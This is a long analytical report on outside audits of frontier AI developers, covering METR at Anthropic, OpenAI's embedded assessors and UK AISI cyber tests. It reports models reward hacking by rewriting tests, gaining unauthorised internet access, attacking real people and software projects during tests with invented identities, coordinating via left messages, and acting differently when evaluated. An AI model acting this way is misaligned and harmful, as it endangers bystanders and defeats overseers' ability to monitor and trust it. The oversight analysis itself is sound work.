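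METR could have overestimated the acceleration, because the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also have underestimated the acceleration if automating more of the research speeds up progress further. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

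On the same day, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report. After reading the public report, a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is probably the best evidence so far that deep access is useful. In May METR could call Anthropic's argument weak, but by November it could say that the public report understated the facts, which no outside reader could have established.

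METR's criticism that Anthropic's public risk report understated something is better evidence of METR's independence than the main finding, because few companies would want an auditor to write that. The main finding, that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, was awkward for a chief executive who had just called for a slowdown, but it could also have pleased investors ahead of the share listing planned for later that month.

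### What a reader can still check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could freely publish its conclusions about risk and say how far they depended on missing information. It included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. METR admits in its summary that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal on a question this important.

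Outsiders can partly check the main estimate. Anthropic had published its own figure of 1.7 for the acceleration with the model Haiku 5.5, and METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can also test Anthropic's released models. But thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at those models could argue that the pace jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise didn't change. The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on models that finished training between July and October and that outsiders can't use. If Anthropic releases any of them, independent testers can check their scores.

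Readers have much less information about causes. They can follow METR's reasoning about computing power and staff polls, but they can't reconstruct the 80% estimate. According to thezvi, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust the finding that nothing obvious will slow progress over the next year. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the evidence found it ambiguous and were very unsure how to combine it into one picture.

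McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about. This is plausible, since a study of how AI speeds up AI research is bound to contain advice on how to do it. But the safety and commercial reasons apply to the same passages, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a given redaction. Anthropic could reduce the problem by giving an unredacted copy to its Long-Term Benefit Trust or to a government body with experts who could check METR's reasoning in private.

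### How much assurance this provides

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is the best practice as of January 2026, when auditors relied heavily on what companies told them and mostly assessed particular systems. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

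By these descriptions, the November study probably reaches AAL-1 comfortably and meets part of AAL-2. METR saw training records, data on computing power and results for unreleased models, and it interviewed staff, as Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to do. It also formed its own view, even contradicting Anthropic's public report. But it worked largely from data Anthropic supplied, and it studied only one question. An audit of the whole company would also have to cover areas such as misuse, protection against model theft, and harms to users like addiction.

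The October arrangement could reach AAL-2 if METR uses its access to examine more of these areas. It is unlikely to go higher soon. Six people with employee-like access might notice if a record contradicted what staff told them, but they could not rule out that someone had kept an important record from them.

The heavy redactions do not necessarily lower the level, which describes how well the auditor knows the company. An audit can therefore be rigorous and still leave the public with little to examine. Brundage and colleagues expect the public to see summaries or redacted versions of some audits, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full text. Three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, so METR has some influence over the standard people will use to judge its work.

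### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. AI evaluators also have reason to stay. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. An evaluator who is there all year can notice that a safeguard has changed since the last report.

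In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the comparison with bank examiners is unfavorable to Anthropic. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He thinks six people with an employee's access would also receive an employee's volume of documents, and would spend most of their time keeping up. From experience with security audits, he expects real findings in the few areas they reach and "sampling error dressed up as assurance" in the rest. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, was more enthusiastic and hoped other developers would follow.

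Krell is right about coverage. The November study took 11 weeks to address one question, and at that pace a team could complete fewer than five a year. But six people may be enough to investigate a few of the largest risks well, as long as METR makes clear what it hasn't examined and can choose its own subjects. METR can probably afford more staff, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

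It matters more that Anthropic chose METR and let it in voluntarily. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order the bank to change. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but developers do give it access to models and free use of them. Losing that access would hurt its research, and its admission about the spring pilot suggests that this concern affects its choices. However, METR has more freedom to speak than a bank examiner, whose reports are normally confidential.

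Companies in other industries also choose their own auditors, and the usual remedy is to supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, with the power to withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation. They also recommend disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. METR's arrangement with Anthropic could meet most of these conditions without changing Anthropic's ownership. Neither these conditions nor the reported terms of the arrangement would give METR the power to stop anything.

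Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed that threshold. A bank examiner who reached a similar conclusion about a bank's reserves could take it to a regulator with the power to act. At Anthropic, management applies the policy, and McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands relative to the threshold.

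## OpenAI's outside assessors and the transparency of training runs

Two months after Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. They will mostly study how OpenAI's models behave during training and inside the company, which outsiders have rarely been able to examine.

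### Why a release test can come too late

Developers usually train a frontier model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to repair a program and the grader checks only whether the program passes its tests, a model that rewrites the tests gets full marks and becomes more likely to cheat again. Researchers call this reward hacking. An evaluation before release might reveal the habit, but by then the model may also have learned to behave well whenever it recognises an evaluation. Training records can show what the grader was rewarding.

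Models also act during training, because many RL tasks give them tools and computers. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that in September 2026 an internal research model at OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. A release test can't prevent harm that a model does before the test.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. The public knows about these failures because OpenAI chose to publish the account.

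Governments learn something about large training runs, but not much about how the models behave. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of training. A machine doing a billion billion of these per second would take almost four months to reach that total. The notice is due within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of the developer learning that it will, so it can arrive before training ends.

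The notice must show that the model meets the threshold. It doesn't have to describe which behaviour the training rewards, whether the model has tried to leave its test environment, or how staff responded. The developer can continue without the Commission's permission. Because the threshold is based on computation, a short RL run that made an already notified model deceptive would not require a new notice. The Act imposes other duties on developers of these models, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. But the framework OpenAI wrote to meet those duties covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

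### A safety case for continuing to train

On 28 September 2026, while training of its most capable models was paused, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe.

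Such a case would have to support roughly three claims: that training is not teaching the model to misbehave, that the model cannot escape if it does misbehave, and that staff would notice in time to stop it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes practices that could provide the evidence.

- For alignment, developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating and adjust graders to penalise it. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks the run.
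- For containment, they would use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which it works, and fix the gaps they found. They would test every service the model can reach in the same way.
- For monitoring, they would watch the model's actions live and keep records that no agent can alter. Automated graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that earned points for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide what it was doing.

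The research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then decide whether to accept the safety case, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. Each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and the company would consider both in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

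Giving several people a veto is stricter than letting one executive decide, since any of them can stop the run. But they all work for the company, and a chief executive who wanted the run to continue could pressure each of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. That seems right for training, where a blocked attempt may be the clearest early evidence of what the model has learned.

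Safety cases are harder to write for training than for deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The system changes during a training run, so an argument that was sound at first could be out of date within days. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, and calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". Its proposal therefore firmly requires only documentation, which could fall well short of a convincing argument.

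By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the OpenAI Foundation board committee that can halt a release. The wording leaves open which decisions get that review. The older Preparedness Framework already extended its safeguard requirements to development, but only for models that reached the "Critical" level.

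### Apollo Research: four claims about subversion

OpenAI signed the four agreements on 16 November. Apollo Research has the most detailed assignment, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In December 2024 it tested six frontier models and found that several could scheme when strongly nudged towards a goal, according to its *Scheming research*. It has since tested OpenAI models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

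Now Apollo will also examine how the models came to behave as they do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Nothing in training rewarded a model for subversion, meaning covert work against its developers' intentions.
2. Even demanding tests and red-teaming fail to bring out such behaviour.
3. No model has tried it while OpenAI was using the model internally.
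4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, monitoring could pick up that reasoning.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. Apollo could read thousands of transcripts and find no sign of a model working against its developers, but that would be reassuring only if such a sign would have shown up. The first claim needs different evidence, so OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), relevant training data, records of changes staff made during training, and behaviour that the monitors flagged. If a model cheated in a later test, Apollo could look for similar behaviour in the checkpoints and check whether a grader had rewarded it.

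Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and must say which questions it couldn't assess.

The terms for information from employees are stricter. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. If it couldn't get the logs, it would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its findings. The rule protects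 OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but gives it control over some of the evidence that only staff can provide.

OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can ask it to add more people. If anyone else contacts the assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee worried about their manager might not contact the assessors under that rule.

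### METR: the largest reinforcement-learning run

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will be able to sample checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities for studying the run, within the agreed limits on access, and can design experiments to bring out bad behaviour. This may be the pilot's most direct scrutiny of training, because METR can follow a single run and look for when a problem first appeared.

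Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October METR had written that independent experimenters would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That would include training code and simulation tools, which would let an assessor test explanations by rerunning part of the training, instead of only suggesting them.

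Time could be another constraint. When METR and another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. OpenAI's largest run will presumably also produce far too many transcripts for people to read, so what METR finds could depend on which ones it samples.

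OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor models. There is reason to expect results, since METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

### Goodfire: looking inside the model for OpenAI's researchers

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. This could catch problems that the other assessments miss, such as when a model's written reasoning looks harmless but its internal activity resembles that of a model deceiving someone. However, interpreting such activity is still difficult.

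This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right. If Goodfire helps fix a model during training, it will partly be judging its own work in any later assessment of that model. There may also be a commercial interest. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may still want to avoid a public quarrel with a major partner.

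### Transluce: six weeks on OpenAI's own tests

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the evaluations that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training. If those evaluations miss deception or reward hacking, a good score is weak evidence that the model is aligned. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety case documentation. They can also run some of their own tests.

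OpenAI must approve each participating Transluce staff member and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. It provides computing power, devices and a workspace but does not pay Transluce or its staff. Transluce can ask for more access at any point, and OpenAI decides on each request. The final report will list what Transluce asked for, what it got and how any refusals affected its conclusions. This disclosure is useful because readers can judge an assessment much better when they know what the assessors couldn't see.

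Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results on internal-only models. If Transluce found that a released model rarely deceived its users but an unreleased one often did, it could publish only the first finding. Six weeks is also short for judging a whole set of evaluations, though both sides plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027.

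### Why it matters that the SSC gets the full report

The SSC will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, presumably including those on internal-only models. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and, if that doesn't resolve them, directly to the SSC.

This connects an outside audit to OpenAI's ownership structure. Transluce can't stop anything, and it could lose its access when the pilot ends, but the SSC can halt a release, and it belongs to the Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceptive in ways OpenAI's tests had missed, the committee could demand better tests before release, even if the public knew nothing of the problem. The committee doesn't appear to have its own staff, so a report from people who don't work for management could be particularly useful to it.

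The arrangement also depends on the committee being willing to disagree with the company. Directors who also sit on the company's board may make up a majority of the SSC, and they could read a damning report and decide that management was already handling the problem. Still, Transluce can appeal to someone who doesn't report to Altman. At Meta or xAI, an assessor with the same contract could appeal only to a board that the chief executive can elect.

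### The argument over "employee-like access"

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have overlooked. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company decides much of what the investigators may examine.

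OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing its key safety claims. This argument has some merit, because a team that wants to know whether RL rewarded deception needs checkpoints and transcripts more than it needs everyone's messages, and wider access creates more opportunities for leaks.

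The lack of an industry standard is a weaker defence of the gap between the promise and the pilot. Anyone can compare an assessor's access with an employee's without one, and Anthropic had already given METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Some common rules also exist, and Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for outside evaluations.

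ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the voluntary White House Accord it had signed in September, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly meets that commitment but does not meet Altman's. He is still glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to, and hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to the original promise. His judgement seems fair, particularly since OpenAI and Transluce have already agreed to aim for broader access next year.

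### Three dismissals

Limits on talking to staff were sensitive because OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation.

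Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that he was being fired for how he communicated with METR. He said nobody specified what he had done or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

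OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. The company did not give a more specific reason, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

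In both accounts, contact with outside organisations was part of the dispute. The accounts differ on whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was why they lost their jobs. Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. An employer may have good legal reasons not to publish such evidence, but OpenAI could show it to the SSC, one of the bodies the researchers addressed in their letter.

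The letter urged OpenAI to honour its promise of embedded auditors, ensure its models can be monitored and support open discussion with outside researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that it also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. The November agreements included METR, which answered the fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut METR off. But Korbak said the terms showed that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly.

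The effect on other employees may outlast the dispute. Researchers on the list of approved contacts at least know they may talk to the assessors, but anyone else must now weigh a formal restriction and three recent dismissals before raising a problem.

### What the perplexity figures reveal

In late November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, measures pretraining progress from GPT-3.5 onwards by how well successive models predict the company's internal code. The test uses "held-out" material, meaning material kept out of training. OpenAI did not release its training data.

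Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. For N tokens, log-perplexity is −(1/N) × the sum of ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero. The third column of this table gives the geometric mean of those probabilities, assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice.

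| Model | Log-perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He therefore proposes a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. They would then set the next limit.

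Outsiders could infer quite a lot from the figures. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which suggests that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. The scores improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, with a further gap to the next internal model. Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. METR, by contrast, attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to the company's use of AI. Both estimates may be right, since they concern different companies and METR's covers more than pretraining, but no outsider appears to have checked OpenAI's.

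The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that measurement explains the graph's shape, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts a line of code into 25 tokens and the model scores 0.8 on each, where lower is better, while a second model's tokenizer cuts the line into 20 tokens and that model scores 1.0 on each. Both total 20, so they predict the line equally well, but the second looks worse because its score per token is higher. If the newer tokenizer produced longer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the graph could hide some of the progress after GPT-4.

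Microsoft avoided this problem because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and has access to the same test data. It reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Other developers would need a shared dataset and a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the average per byte of text. For now, OpenAI's figures are hard to verify because most outsiders can't see its internal code or confirm that none of it got into the training data.

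Perplexity also gives no direct information about alignment or what a model learns in RL. Letting a model reason before it answers greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay under a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable model. Perplexity figures are still a better basis for limits than the amount of computation, which the EU threshold uses. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a count of operations would miss.

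Ajeya Cotra of METR wants other companies to publish comparable figures. Mowshowitz calls on Anthropic in particular to do so, but thinks its stock-market listing may prevent this for now. He says the company is in a quiet period until 14 December, during which securities law makes new disclosures risky, and investors could sue over a figure that Anthropic left out of its registration statement.

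## Government red-teaming: the UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, unlike METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which are private organisations. AISI tests frontier models, often before release, and much of its work is red-teaming. In 2026 it found that an Anthropic model could take over a simulated company network. It also found that a new OpenAI model would sometimes attack outsiders in a simulation without being asked to. Between these two results, AISI had a security incident in which models it was testing targeted real people.

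### What AISI can ask for

The UK government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its founding document, says it should inform policy in Britain and abroad and supply technical tools for regulation. AISI is not a regulator, and no British law requires a developer to hand over a model before release or lets AISI block a release. If AISI concluded that a model was too dangerous, it could tell the developer, advise ministers and publish its findings, but the developer could still release the model.

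Access to unreleased models therefore depends on developers' consent, and any company can stop sending AISI its models, although none can dismiss AISI's staff. AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and it has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. As a trusted tester, it can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, which shows what a model could do for someone who got round them. Developers also benefit because, as AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out, state-backed evaluators can draw on national security expertise. AISI has also tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, so it can compare a new model with its predecessors.

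The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does similar work and also relies on developers' cooperation. Its predecessor and AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 the two governments' testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Governments can test such models without the developer's cooperation, but only after their release.

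### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

Many tests of hacking ability give a model one problem at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many steps across several machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

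In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. This version also finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

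With only ten attempts, a rise from three successes to six could easily be due to chance. The result on the second network is better evidence of improvement. The longer record also suggests fast progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

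The simulated attack was easier than a real one would usually be, because nobody was defending the network and the model lost nothing by setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test may still have understated the danger, because AISI capped how much computation each attempt could use, and the model was still improving when it reached the cap.

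When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it withheld the model from general release. According to *That Mythos moment*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI had early access, so Anthropic may have known some of the results when it made that decision. The public learned of them later in April. There is no public evidence that AISI's findings changed the decision. They were still useful because a company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell may be exaggerating for publicity, and a government body had checked this claim.

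### A test that targeted real people

In late July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. It gave them live internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. On the morning of 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff read the model's records and found that it had tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

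AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, the model used invented identities to press a maintainer of a software project to accept code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

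Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in a single run out of 35 (3%). These percentages are poor guides to how often the models would do this elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

Willison, a software developer and blogger, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the models' network access. Without that restriction or the missing filters, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the models attacked real targets. AISI accepts much of this criticism. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and an error in some of the instructions led them to believe that the challenge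 had no legitimate solution. But the setup does not fully explain the models' behavior, since in some runs a model targeted outsiders even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI could not tell how far the models believed that the people they were deceiving were fictional.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the public learned of the incident on 4 August, a week after AISI discovered it. Anthropic and OpenAI already knew, because AISI was investigating it with them. Neither company appears to have withdrawn or delayed a model as a result. The clearest changes were at AISI, which promised to limit internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that can block a model's actions as they happen. It also planned to have METR, an outside organisation, review the incident.

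### When the test is misconfigured

AISI connected its models to the internet deliberately, but in other tests the connection was a mistake. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models reached real organisations during cyber evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it real access. Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July, although the earliest dated from April, and the fourth in September.

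To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. Anthropic found nothing else as severe. No team of people could read that many transcripts, but the result depends on how reliably one Claude model recognises misconduct by another.

Models from Meta and Google also reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several developers, ran some of the evaluations involved in these incidents. It also uncovered a further case, which OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. OpenAI kept using the firm, which published its results on OpenAI's newest model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Few organisations can do this work, and when several developers share a contractor, one faulty setup can affect all of them.

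Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations from 23 July, a week before it publicly disclosed the first three incidents. The suspension does not seem to have covered AISI, whose runs with Mythos 5 continued until 28 July. AISI dates the earliest unsanctioned action to 25 July, so cutting off its access on 23 July as well would have prevented all 17 that Mythos 5 took.

Suspending the tests protected bystanders, but it also removed an outside check on the ability that had just caused the trouble. Anthropic could go on testing by itself, but outsiders would have to trust the results it reported. OpenAI was in a similar position, because its models had attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. On 7 August OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier evaluations, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test its next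 model, GPT-6 Astra. This seems better than a long suspension, provided the testers follow the recommendations and someone checks that they do.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI based part of its testing of Astra on what had happened in July, to see whether the model would attack people and projects unrelated to its task. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. This time, other AI models simulated the response to every action, so no real systems were involved.

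OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model, gives AISI's results for two sets of instructions. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. A clear rule greatly reduced the attacks, but relying on such rules requires anticipating which ones a model will need.

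AISI published its own account on 28 September. It found that Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

OpenAI's own testing had suggested the opposite. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Anyone who had read only the announcement would have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem in Astra, although it had grown in AISI's test. Both results can be correct, because a model may respect limits in the situations its developer tests and ignore them in slightly different ones.

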